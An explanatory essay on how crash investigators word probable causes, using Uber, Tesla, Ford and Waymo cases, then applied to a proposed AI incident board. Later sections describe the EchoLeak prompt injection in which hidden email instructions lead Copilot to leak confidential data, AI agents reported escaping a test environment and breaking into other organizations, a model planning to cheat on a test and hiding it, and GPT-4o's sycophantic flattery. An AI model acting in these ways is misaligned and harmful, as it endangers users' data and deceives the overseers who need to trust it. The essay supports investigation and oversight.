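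Uber had given the operator at least three weeks of training, banned phones and installed a camera facing her. But supervisors rarely watched the recordings, and investigators found no evidence that anyone had checked hers. The company knew phones were a problem, since it had caught 18 operators using them between April 2017 and February 2018 and fired nine. About five months before the crash, it had cut the number of operators per car from two to one, which let it run more cars. It had no safety division, and its head of operations was also its safety manager, despite having no experience in safety management.

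Arizona did not require Uber to apply for permission or submit a safety plan as long as someone was in the car.

### The operator first, Uber second

The NTSB gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated system because her phone had distracted her. It listed three failings by Uber as contributing factors: inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and a lack of measures to keep them alert. It attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. It also listed the state transportation department's insufficient oversight and the pedestrian's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs.

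The statement omits the software's failure to recognize a pedestrian and the one-second delay, though both are in the report. Someone who read only the statement could easily conclude that the operator, not the car, had failed.

The findings give a different impression, since 11 of the 19 concern Uber and only two are mainly about the operator's attention. One of those two calls her distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency", the tendency to stop watching a machine closely because it usually works. If her distraction was typical, Uber should have expected it. The NTSB wrote that people are "very poor" at monitoring automation for failures.

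The ranking is surprising given who approved it. The Board had only three members at the time. Two of them, Robert Sumwalt and Jennifer Homendy, objected in other cases to explanations that stopped at the last person's mistake. The third, Bruce Landsberg, wrote separately that Uber had also been complacent when it removed the second operator.

There is a case for putting the operator first. She knew that Uber banned phones, and Uber's design relied on her as the safeguard in an emergency. Two of the usual rules for choosing a cause are to pick the one nearest in time or the most blameworthy, and both plausibly point to her. But a rule based on what is easiest to change would probably point to Uber. After the crash, the company ended the one-second delay and left Volvo's braking on during tests. In Uber's simulation of the crash, a version of its software from six months later began braking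 more than four seconds before the original impact.

The operator was also the only one to face criminal charges. Insurance Journal (2019) reported shortly before the Board's vote that county prosecutors had not yet decided whether to charge her. A grand jury indicted her for negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, a lesser charge, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

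The NTSB's wording should not be blamed for the decision to charge the operator and not Uber. The police had obtained the streaming records themselves, so prosecutors had the strongest evidence against her without needing the NTSB's opinion. A prosecutor from another Arizona county had announced in March 2019, eight months before the NTSB's vote, that there was no basis for criminal charges against Uber.

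### Four Tesla crashes

Tesla's Autopilot is a driver assistance system that steers, brakes and accelerates but needs constant supervision. Engineers call this partial automation, or Level 2 on a scale from 0 to 5. Uber was aiming for Level 4, where the system does all the driving within a limited area.

On May 7, 2016, near Williston, Florida, a Tesla Model S on Autopilot drove at 74 mph under the trailer of a truck that was turning left across its path, killing the Tesla's driver. The NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017) calculated that the two drivers could have had up to 10.4 seconds to see each other. Autopilot did not react because Tesla had not designed it to detect crossing traffic. The Tesla's driver had used Autopilot for 37 minutes of the trip, and the car detected his hands on the wheel for 25 seconds of that time.

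Tesla's manual advised drivers to use Autopilot only on highways and limited-access roads, but the car let them use it elsewhere. Board member Christopher Hart wrote that very few owners read the manual and that the name "Autopilot" might lead people to think they didn't have to pay attention.

The second crash killed Walter Huang, an Apple engineer, in Mountain View, California, on March 23, 2018. His Tesla Model X veered left toward the wedge of pavement between two diverging lanes and hit a concrete barrier at more than 70 mph, according to The Almanac. A crash cushion in front of the barrier might have saved him, but nobody had repaired it after an earlier collision.

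The NTSB's *Partial Automation Investigations* also lists a January 2018 crash into a parked fire truck in Culver City, California, and a March 2019 crash in Delray Beach, Florida, that closely resembled the Williston crash. The table compares the four probable-cause statements.

| Crash | Probable cause | Contributing factors |
|---|---|---|
| Williston, 2016 | The truck driver did not yield; the car's driver was inattentive because he relied too much on Autopilot | Autopilot's design let him stop paying attention and ignore Tesla's guidance |
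| Culver City, 2018 | The driver was inattentive and relied too much on Autopilot; its design let him stop paying attention; he used it against Tesla's guidance | None |
| Mountain View, 2018 | Autopilot steered the car out of its lane because of its limitations; the driver did not respond, probably because of a phone game and too much reliance on Autopilot | Tesla's monitoring of the driver was ineffective; for the severity of his injuries, California agencies' failure to report and repair the damaged cushion |
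| Delray Beach, 2019 | The truck driver did not yield; the car's driver was inattentive because he relied too much on Autopilot | Autopilot's design let him stop paying attention; Tesla did not limit where drivers could use it; the federal regulator had no way to check for such limits |

Only the Mountain View statement lists the automated system first, probably because Autopilot took an action there, whereas at Williston it failed to do something Tesla had never designed it to do. Ethiopia's investigators named MCAS, which had also acted on its own, as the probable cause of the 737 MAX crash there. A car that swerves toward a barrier also seems more abnormal than one that doesn't brake.

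But the NTSB did not classify design weaknesses consistently. It listed a design that let drivers stop paying attention as part of the probable cause in Culver City and only as a contributing factor in the two Florida crashes. In Mountain View, it also listed a similar weakness, in how Tesla monitored drivers, as a contributing factor. None of the statements includes a reason for the difference.

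The Williston statement also has an unusual contributing factor. The NTSB wrote that Autopilot's design contributed to the driver's *overreliance*, not to the crash itself. This wording, which is close to the ATSB's link-by-link test, may have been easier to defend. The design plainly made overreliance possible, but nobody could know whether this driver would have watched the road if the car had warned him sooner.

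### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who had only limited control over an automated system but takes the blame when it fails, which protects the system and its makers. Her examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, in which people suddenly had to take over from automation they did not fully understand.

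Much of the Tempe report supports her argument. Uber turned off Volvo's automatic braking, delayed braking by its own system, and removed the second operator from the car. Each decision made the company rely more on the remaining operator to monitor an automated system, a job that people are known to do badly. The Board still listed that operator's failure first in its statement of probable cause.

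The word "overreliance" has a similar effect in the statements about Tesla. It describes a mistake by the driver, although it would be just as accurate to say that the system had given him too much reason to trust it. People stay alert when a machine fails every few minutes, but they learn to look away when it works for months, and investigators then find that they relied on it too much.

The best argument for including the Tempe operator's inattention in the account of the crash is that she had a real task and wasn't doing it. Complacency explains how someone's attention drifts after an hour of uneventful driving, but this operator started a show on her phone before the car left Uber's garage. She could probably have saved the pedestrian if she had been watching the road. Leaving out her inattention to be kind to her would have made the account false and given other operators less reason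 to put their phones away.

Elish's defenders could answer that the Board could have named both the operator and Uber in the probable cause, as it named both the driver and Autopilot in its Mountain View report three months later. The operator's conduct would still have been on the record, but nobody could have taken it for the whole explanation.

The other part of the reply is that the reports reached the companies even when the probable cause did not name them. All six Tempe recommendations went to organizations, including one for Uber to finish setting up a safety management system. In the press, METRO Magazine led its story with the Uber division's "inadequate safety culture" rather than the phone. By the time of the vote, Uber had gone back to two operators, installed cameras that sounded a chime when the driver looked away for several seconds, and cut its top testing speed from 45 mph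 to 25. It made most of these changes after internal and outside reviews, and the investigators had also told it about problems as they found them. These changes support having investigations but are little evidence about how to word their conclusions.

This reply is harder to defend in Tesla's case. Tesla made Autopilot's warnings stricter in September 2016, a year before the Williston report, but a driver on a highway could still go three minutes without touching the wheel before the first warning. The NTSB then asked Tesla and five other carmakers to restrict such systems to suitable roads and to monitor drivers better. Most of the companies responded, but Tesla had not by the Mountain View meeting in February 2020. In the meantime, another driver had died at Delray Beach when a Tesla traveling at 69 mph went under a truck, and the NTSB again began its probable cause statement with the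 truck driver's failure to yield.

Tesla might have responded sooner if the Williston statement had put Autopilot in the probable cause, but the NTSB cannot force anyone to adopt its recommendations. In January 2017, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which can order recalls, found no defect in Autopilot. That finding probably mattered more to Tesla than where the NTSB's statement placed Autopilot.

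### Ford's BlueCruise

The NTSB had a chance to reconsider this approach in March 2026, when it concluded its investigations of two crashes involving BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free partial automation system. Both happened at night in early 2024. In San Antonio, a Ford Mustang Mach-E hit a stopped car at about 75 mph and killed that car's driver. In Philadelphia, another Mach-E hit a stopped car in a work zone at about 72 mph and pushed it into a second stopped car, killing the drivers of both stopped cars. In both crashes, neither the Ford nor its driver braked or steered away before impact.

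The NTSB gave the probable cause of the Philadelphia crash as the driver's failure to respond because of alcohol, possibly made worse by cannabis, and distraction, probably by a phone. It attributed the distraction to her overreliance on and misuse of BlueCruise. The contributing factors were that she was driving about 27 mph over the limit and that Ford had not properly connected its speed management system to BlueCruise, which allowed the car to speed even in a work zone. According to Collision Repair Mag, the probable cause statement for the San Antonio crash also begins with "the driver's failure".

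The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) is more critical of Ford than the Philadelphia statement. The car's camera was supposed to detect distracted drivers, but a brief glance at the road reset the timer. The system also could not distinguish looking at the road from looking at a phone held in front of it, so the Philadelphia driver could have used hers without setting off an alert. The statement cites her probable phone use but does not mention this weakness. The Board did recommend that Ford improve how BlueCruise keeps drivers attentive.

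Ford's spokesperson told CNN, in a story carried by KVIA, that the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise". This may well be true, but it is not very reassuring, because the camera and the braking could work exactly as designed and still fail to prevent either crash. A company can make this defense more easily when the probable cause is the driver's failure to act rather than a design that made the failure likely.

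Putting the driver first makes more sense for the Philadelphia crash than for the Tempe crash. The Philadelphia driver had been drinking and speeding, and either would have been dangerous in an ordinary car. Prosecutors had already charged her with homicide by driving under the influence, and Newsday reported in March 2026 that the case had no trial date.

### When nobody is driving

A driverless taxi has no driver to blame for a crash, so the NTSB might have to name the software or the company in its probable cause. As of December 2026, it had not published a probable cause for any crash of a vehicle operating without a driver or attendant on board.

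In 2017, a truck backed into a stationary shuttle in Las Vegas on the shuttle's first day of service, causing a minor collision. The NTSB's *2021 Comments to NHTSA Framework for ADS Safety ANPRM* (2021) describes the shuttle, which had no steering wheel, as highly automated. The NTSB gave the probable cause as the truck driver's backing into an alley while expecting the shuttle to stop farther away. It said a contributing factor was that the attendant on board was not in a position to take manual control. Both the probable cause and the contributing factor were about people, even though nobody was driving the shuttle.

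The Board's current investigations involve Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company. On January 12, 2026, a Waymo car passed a school bus in Austin, Texas, while children were getting on, according to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The car had stopped and sent a query to a remote assistance agent in Michigan. The agent answered "No", and the car then drove past the bus's extended arms. Land Line reports that five other vehicles also passed the bus and that there was no crash.

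The Board's account was preliminary and did not give a cause. But within two days, School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo’s Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) presented a remote agent's wrong answer as the cause. A Waymo car that can't reliably recognize a stopped school bus has a problem whether or not the agent makes a mistake. Elish's argument seems to apply even here, because the blame went to the nearest human in the system, even though that person was hundreds of miles away in Michigan.

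One agent's mistake would also be a poor explanation for a repeated problem. The school district had reported several such incidents that school year. Waymo issued a recall in December 2025, but it failed to fully address the problem, according to Koopman's *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*. The NTSB began investigating another Austin incident from March 25, according to Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*. In November, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus violations, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

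The other case may be a better test. On January 23, 2026, a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old who was crossing a street on the way to school in Santa Monica, California. The NTSB's *Automated Driving Systems Investigations* describes the child as crossing midblock, as the woman in Tempe was. The NTSB had not determined a probable cause by September. Koopman expected the final report on the school bus incidents to take 12 to 24 months.

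If the Board follows its Tempe statement, it could list the child's crossing as a contributing factor, but there would be no inattentive operator to name as the probable cause. It could still name the child's crossing as the probable cause, particularly if it finds that no driver could have stopped in time. If it finds that the car should have slowed sooner, it will have to fault the software or Waymo, whereas in 2019 it avoided faulting Uber's software.

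## How an AI incident board could state its conclusions

As of early December 2026, no government appears to have an independent board to investigate AI incidents, but members of the US Congress have proposed at least two. The proposals followed several break-ins by AI agents, systems that use software tools to carry out tasks on their own. In July an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* (Smalley, 2026), Anthropic later warned that its own models had done much the same to other organizations.

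*New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes Senator Ed Markey's bill to set up a Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations that closely resembles the NTSB. The president would appoint its five members and the Senate would confirm them for five-year terms, with no more than three from one party. The board could subpoena witnesses and would have its own engineers and malware analysts. It would investigate near misses, gaps in regulation, and hacks by AI agents that affect federal systems or critical infrastructure. The board probably could not investigate a chatbot that gave people dangerous medical advice.

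In November, DiMolfetta (2026) reported on a second proposal in *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*. The U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026), a bill from Mark Warner of Virginia, would create an "Artificial Intelligence Risk Board", but that board would develop tests and best practices.

It is hard to tell whether any of these bills will pass. Smalley counts seven Republicans among the 26 founding members of a new House caucus on AI safety, but the White House opposes regulating AI. Johnson (2026) reports in *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* that Democrats want new rules, while Republicans complain that the government isn't enforcing existing laws.

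Markey's board would work "without assigning legal fault or liability". The NTSB, ICAO and the ATSB all have a similar rule but each states causes differently, so the rule doesn't determine how the board would word its conclusions.

### The Cyber Safety Review Board

The United States has tried such a board for cybersecurity. President Biden created the Cyber Safety Review Board in 2022, modeled on the NTSB and with members from government and industry. Rosenzweig (2026), in *Quo iisti CSRB?*, credits it with reports on the Log4j event, the Lapsus$ hacker group, and a 2023 intrusion into Microsoft's email service that compromised accounts at US government institutions.

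In the Microsoft report, the board concluded that the company's "security culture was inadequate and requires an overhaul". It also criticized Microsoft for relying on a customer to discover the compromise of its most important cryptographic secrets.

In its first conclusion, the cyber board names a company, judges it and tells it what to do in a single sentence. The NTSB would have split this into a cause and a recommendation, and an investigator following ICAO's manual would have replaced "inadequate" with what Microsoft did or didn't do. The NTSB did criticize Uber's safety culture after the Tempe crash, but only as a contributing factor. The cyber board's wording makes clear who is supposed to act, but it is hard to check whether a culture is "inadequate". It would be easier for someone with the records to check whether Microsoft or a customer noticed the intrusion first.

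President Trump disbanded the board on January 21, 2025, while it was investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese intrusion. Rosenzweig doesn't connect this to the wording of its reports. The more obvious lesson is that the board lacked independence, since one president had created it and the next could end it on his first full day in office. The NTSB exists by statute, as Markey's board would. Four Democratic senators asked the Department of Homeland Security to restore the cyber board, according to ExecutiveGov's *Senators Call for Reestablishment of Cyber Attack Investigation Group*, but it had not returned by November 2026.

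That month, Microsoft, the FAA, JPMorgan Chase and the National Security Agency had outages within days of each other. Microsoft blamed a configuration problem and the transportation secretary blamed a router. Rosenzweig thought these explanations might be accurate but found them self-serving. No independent body existed to confirm them or to check the suspicion that AI was involved.

### Laws that require reports but not conclusions

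Legislators have done more about reporting incidents than about investigating them. California's SB 53, as published on the legal site Counsel Stack, requires developers of frontier models (the most powerful ones) to tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours about an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The state's Office of Emergency Services must review the reports it receives from developers. Illinois lawmakers passed a bill in May 2026 with a 72-hour reporting deadline and annual independent audits, according to *Illinois Advances AI Safety Bill With New Oversight Requirements*, and the governor said he would sign it.

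LaRoche's *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (2026) points out that state laws like these do not specify what investigation should follow a report or what evidence the developer must keep. A state could therefore collect many incident reports and still have only the developers' explanations. Congress might also suspend the state laws for three years, under a draft bill described in Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026).

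The European Union's AI Act goes further in Article 73, which covers AI systems in high-risk uses such as hiring and medical devices. The provider must report a serious incident once it has established a causal link between the system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The link can be indirect, so a provider could have to report an incident if its system misread a scan and a doctor then gave the wrong treatment. The provider must then investigate, and it must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This last rule is especially useful because developers naturally respond to a failure by patching it, which can destroy the evidence.

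However, "reasonable likelihood" is a test for when to report, not for what a final report should conclude. The third draft of a separate European code, for the most capable general-purpose models, called for developers to provide the chain of events and a "root cause analysis". Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan noted in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) that the EU had not described how to do such an analysis.

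The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), which Nathaniel Moran of Texas introduced in June, comes closest among federal bills to asking for a cause. Developers would have seven days to report, among other things, a model's attempts to evade human oversight. Reports would have to include any known or suspected "safeguard failure, or other relevant causal or contextual information". Developers could add to them later, which is sensible because few people understand a complicated failure after a week. By late August, the bill had two Democratic cosponsors and no recorded votes, according to PolicyRisk.

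None of these provisions requires a probable cause, a list of contributing factors, or a ranking. Any view about how an AI board should write its conclusions is therefore an inference from transport, which differs from AI in one important way.

### Running the failure again

Investigators can sometimes rerun an AI system itself with one thing changed, which is impossible with a crashed plane. Boeing's engineers came fairly close when they reproduced the Air Florida crash in a simulator, but a simulator is only a model of the plane.

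EchoLeak, a flaw researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot in 2025, shows how this could work. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions, and Copilot, an AI assistant with access to the inbox, could follow them and reveal confidential information. An investigator could give Copilot the same email many times, with its existing filter for malicious instructions and then with a stronger one.

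Suppose, using made-up numbers, that Copilot leaks information in 60 of 200 runs with the existing filter and in 6 of 200 with the stronger one. At most about 6 of the 60 leaks would have happened anyway, so the stronger filter would have prevented at least about 54 of them, or 90 percent. This is a quantitative version of the but-for test. In an incident like this one, the weak filter was probably necessary for the leak, and 90 percent is well above the ATSB's 66 percent standard.

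If Copilot had still leaked in 24 runs with the stronger filter, the same calculation would give at least 36 of 60, or 60 percent. That would satisfy a civil court but would not be enough on its own for the ATSB. In both cases, the weak filter would be a contributing factor under ICAO's definition, because the stronger one made a leak less likely.

Some factors are much easier to change than others. In May 2025 xAI's chatbot, Grok, brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI attributed this to a change in the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model. An investigator could test that explanation in an afternoon by asking Grok the same questions with and without the change. Removing something from the model's training is much harder because it requires training another version of the model.

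Ezell and colleagues sort causes into system factors, such as training and the system prompt; contextual factors, such as the task and the tools; and cognitive errors, such as overlooking or misunderstanding an input. They place cognitive errors closest to the incident but trace them back to the system and its context. This is useful because a finding that stops at "the agent misunderstood the email," like one that stops at pilot error, describes the failure without explaining why it happened.

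### What can spoil a rerun

To repeat a failure, investigators need the same model version, its settings, the random seed (the number that determines its chance choices), all of its input, and the same software around it. Developers update their models often, so Ezell and colleagues recommend logging every change. Investigators may also need the state of whatever the agent was working on. One agent with access to a user's computer made it unusable by changing the system, and nobody could repeat that without a copy of the machine from before the changes.

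Many of these records don't last long. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and that both Anthropic and OpenAI let approved customers opt out of storage. Johnson reports that OpenAI's agents breached a statistics portal used by Australia's social services agency in June 2026, and that the company learned of it in August. A 30-day default would have deleted the logs before anyone knew to look for them. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping logs longer when an agent does something risky, such as spending a user's money. This seems better than keeping everything, since complete logs contain a lot of private information.

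Chance also matters because the same model can respond differently to the same input. If a failure happens once in 10,000 runs, an investigator who tries 1,000 runs will see no failures about nine times out of ten and could wrongly conclude that the system is safe. Rare failures are often the most important, and measuring their causes may take hundreds of thousands of runs.

Secrecy is another obstacle. One public database lists "distributional bias" as the cause of a chatbot's offensive remarks about minorities, which is roughly what an outsider can infer without the company's records. With more information, an investigator might have traced the remarks to faulty instructions for the people who rated the chatbot's answers, which is something a company can fix.

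Many models also write out their reasoning before they act, and these notes can look like a confession. OpenAI researchers once found a model's plan to cheat on a test in such notes. But the notes don't always match the reasoning that produced the answer, and training a model not to write about cheating can teach it to hide the cheating. Investigators should probably treat the notes like a witness's statement, as a lead to check.

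### Three versions of one conclusion

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and agreed with them far too readily, a fault known as sycophancy. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and published an account of the failure. The update included several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. OpenAI thought each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that the changes "may have played a part in tipping the scales on sycophancy when combined", as quoted by Ezell and colleagues. OpenAI also acknowledged that it had no specific test for sycophancy before the release, and that it released the update even though some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off.

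The three statements below are illustrations. No official body wrote them, and all of the facts come from OpenAI.

In the NTSB's form, the conclusion might be:

> The probable cause of the incident was OpenAI's release of an update to GPT-4o without an adequate process for detecting sycophancy. A contributing factor was a combination of training changes that made the model more likely to flatter users.

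In ICAO's form:

> Causes: (1) Changes to the model's training probably combined to make it sycophantic. (2) The update went into general use after some testers had expressed concern about the model's behavior. Contributing factor: The tests before release did not include a specific measure of sycophancy.

In the ATSB's form:

> Contributing factors: (1) The combined changes to training made the model sycophantic. (2) OpenAI's tests before release did not specifically measure sycophancy. *[Safety issue]* (3) OpenAI's release process allowed good test results to outweigh testers' concerns. *[Safety issue]*

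The NTSB version puts the company first only because its author chose that order. A board that reasoned as the NTSB did at Tempe could have put the model's flattery first and the release process second.

The ICAO version starts with the training because the training happened first. In transport reports, chronological order tends to put organizations first, but here it puts a technical step before a management decision, although the same company was responsible for both.

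The ATSB version has no ranking, but its labels draw attention to the missing test and the release process, which are the parts that matter for the future. OpenAI won't make exactly the same training changes again, but a weak release process could let through an update with a different fault.

OpenAI wrote only that the training changes "may" have played a part, which is too weak to make them a contributing factor under the ATSB's standard, but nobody disputes that the test was missing. An organization's role is usually the hardest thing to prove in aviation, but it may often be the easiest in AI, because people can read a company's release checklist but not a model's reasons. It is less certain that a test would have prevented the release, since OpenAI released the update despite a warning from its testers.

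An investigator with access to the old and new versions of the model could strengthen the weak part of the conclusion by asking both the same questions and measuring how much more the new one flattered people. Separating the effects of the three changes would take more work, because testing every combination requires eight versions, most of which OpenAI would have to train specially.

Even then, the results might not show which change mattered most. The table uses made-up figures for just two of the changes.

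**Illustration: two changes that do harm only in combination**

| Version of the model | Flattering answers per 100 |
|---|---|
| Neither change | 5 |
| New feedback training only | 7 |
| New memory training only | 6 |
| Both changes | 30 |

In the version with both changes, removing the feedback training prevents 24 flattering answers and removing the memory training prevents 23. These add up to 47, although the two changes together added only 25. The Air Florida case raised the same problem, with poorer data. A board can use reruns to show that both changes were necessary and to measure their joint effect, but not to divide the blame between two changes that did harm only together.

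### One cause or a list

The best reason for an AI board to rank causes, and to put an organization first, is accountability. A pilot can lose a license and an airline can lose its permission to fly, but a model can't be held accountable. If a board's first line is "the model misread an instruction", no person or company has to respond. The board should therefore name whoever was responsible for preventing the failure and could have done so. It wouldn't need to know exactly why the model behaved as it did, just as the NTSB could name Boeing without finding out who had opened the door plug.

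Without such a rule, the board may blame whoever was closest to the incident. Many AI agents ask a user to approve their actions, and a user who has clicked "approve" two hundred times without trouble will probably click it again. A board that listed that click as the first cause would repeat what the NTSB did with the safety driver at Tempe.

The case for a list is that several organizations usually contribute to an AI failure. In an incident like EchoLeak, one company might train the model, another build the assistant around it, and a third decide which inboxes it can read. Ezell and colleagues point out that different causes suggest fixes to different people. If the board names only the model's developer at the top, the other two may think the report is not about them. Ranking the causes is also harder to justify when a combination of them led to the harm.

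A board that lists several factors could keep most of the accountability of a single "probable cause" statement by naming the organization that controlled each factor. This departs from ICAO's advice on neutral wording, but that advice exists largely to protect individuals, and a company needs less protection than a pilot.

A harder problem is that naming organizations could punish honesty. OpenAI's account of GPT-4o was quite candid, which makes it easy to write a probable cause against the company. A developer that kept no logs and published nothing might receive only a finding of "undetermined". Subpoenas would help, but they can't recover a log that no longer exists. A board could at least report missing records as a separate finding and name whoever failed to keep them.

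### How sure the board should have to be

RAND found that the NTSB wanted more proof in high-profile accidents, and nearly every major AI case would involve a rich company with good lawyers. If the board set its standard of proof in advance, a developer would find it harder to argue that its own case needed conclusive evidence, as Boeing argued about the 737 rudder. The board would also have to state whether the standard applies to each link in the causal chain or to the incident as a whole.

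The coroner in the Lockhart River case objected that a number can make a judgment look like a measurement. Reruns increase this risk because a result such as "90 percent" is a real measurement, but of how a system behaves in a laboratory. The investigator still has to judge how closely the laboratory matched the incident. A board could address this by publishing the number of runs, the failure rates and the known differences from the original conditions next to its conclusion. Other researchers could then repeat the test, which readers of a crash report cannot do.

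### Whether courts may use the report

Under Moran's bill, nobody could use a developer's report against it in a civil, criminal or administrative case, and no government could use the information to regulate the developer or take enforcement action against it, except to enforce the reporting duty itself. The bar on NTSB reports is narrower and covers only civil suits for damages. Moran's bill wouldn't affect liability proved with independent evidence.

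The argument for such protection is that companies will be more open if what they disclose can't be used against them, and that early reports will often be wrong. The argument against it is stronger for AI than for airlines, because the law on who is liable is unsettled. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that lawmakers and legal experts are debating whether to use the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, Federal Trade Commission rules or a new law against companies whose agents break into other people's systems, and that existing law may not give a clear answer. A victim would also need logs that only the developer has. If the developer can put its best evidence in a protected report and let the original logs expire, the victim could be left with no evidence to use.

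Moran's bill protects what companies send to the government, but it doesn't create a board. A board would need its own rule for how its conclusions can be used. The American compromise, which admits the facts as evidence but excludes the probable cause, is a reasonable place to start. It works badly when the facts and the cause are in the same document, so an AI board should probably publish its logs, rerun results and timeline separately from its conclusions.

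### The developer's part in the investigation

According to Johnson, companies like OpenAI and Anthropic largely control how their own incidents are investigated and reported. They let in some outside organizations, such as the evaluator METR, but set the scope and terms. Markey complains that the companies have little incentive to disclose their failures.

An AI board could not simply exclude the developer. The NTSB can put wreckage in a hangar and examine it with its own staff, but an AI board may have to ask the developer for the model, the computers to run it on and someone who understands the code. The developer's engineers would also catch mistakes that the board's staff would miss. Ezell and colleagues suggest letting investigators work with the model on the company's premises or through a special connection, and they cite the British and American government institutes that tested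 OpenAI's o1 model before its release.

The NTSB's party system seems suitable, with developers helping to establish the facts but not to analyze them. Reruns need an extra precaution, because someone who chooses which factor to change and how many times to run the test can influence the result without falsifying anything. The board should choose the tests and write them down in advance, and its own staff should be present when the developer runs them.

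Another approach is to give the industry seats on the board. The Cyber Safety Review Board had members from industry, and Warner's bill would put experts from AI developers on its Risk Board but bar them from votes that would directly benefit them or their employers. Industry seats are easier to defend on a board that writes best practices than on one that names causes. Only a few companies build the most powerful models, so a member from one of them would usually be judging an employer or a rival.

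### Publishing disagreement

Members of an AI board would probably disagree often, because researchers don't yet understand well how training produces particular behavior. If the board published only a majority view, readers might mistake an educated guess for established science. Dissents can also be useful. After the crash of Flight 232, Jim Burnett's dissent drew attention to the plane's design.

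On the other hand, a developer can quote a dissent for years as proof that the experts were divided. That risk is greater on a board with seats divided by party, where a three-to-two vote could look political even if the members disagreed only about the evidence. One remedy is to require dissenting members to identify the finding they reject and the evidence or test that would change their minds. Such a test is often only hypothetical after a crash, but somebody may be able to run it on an AI system.
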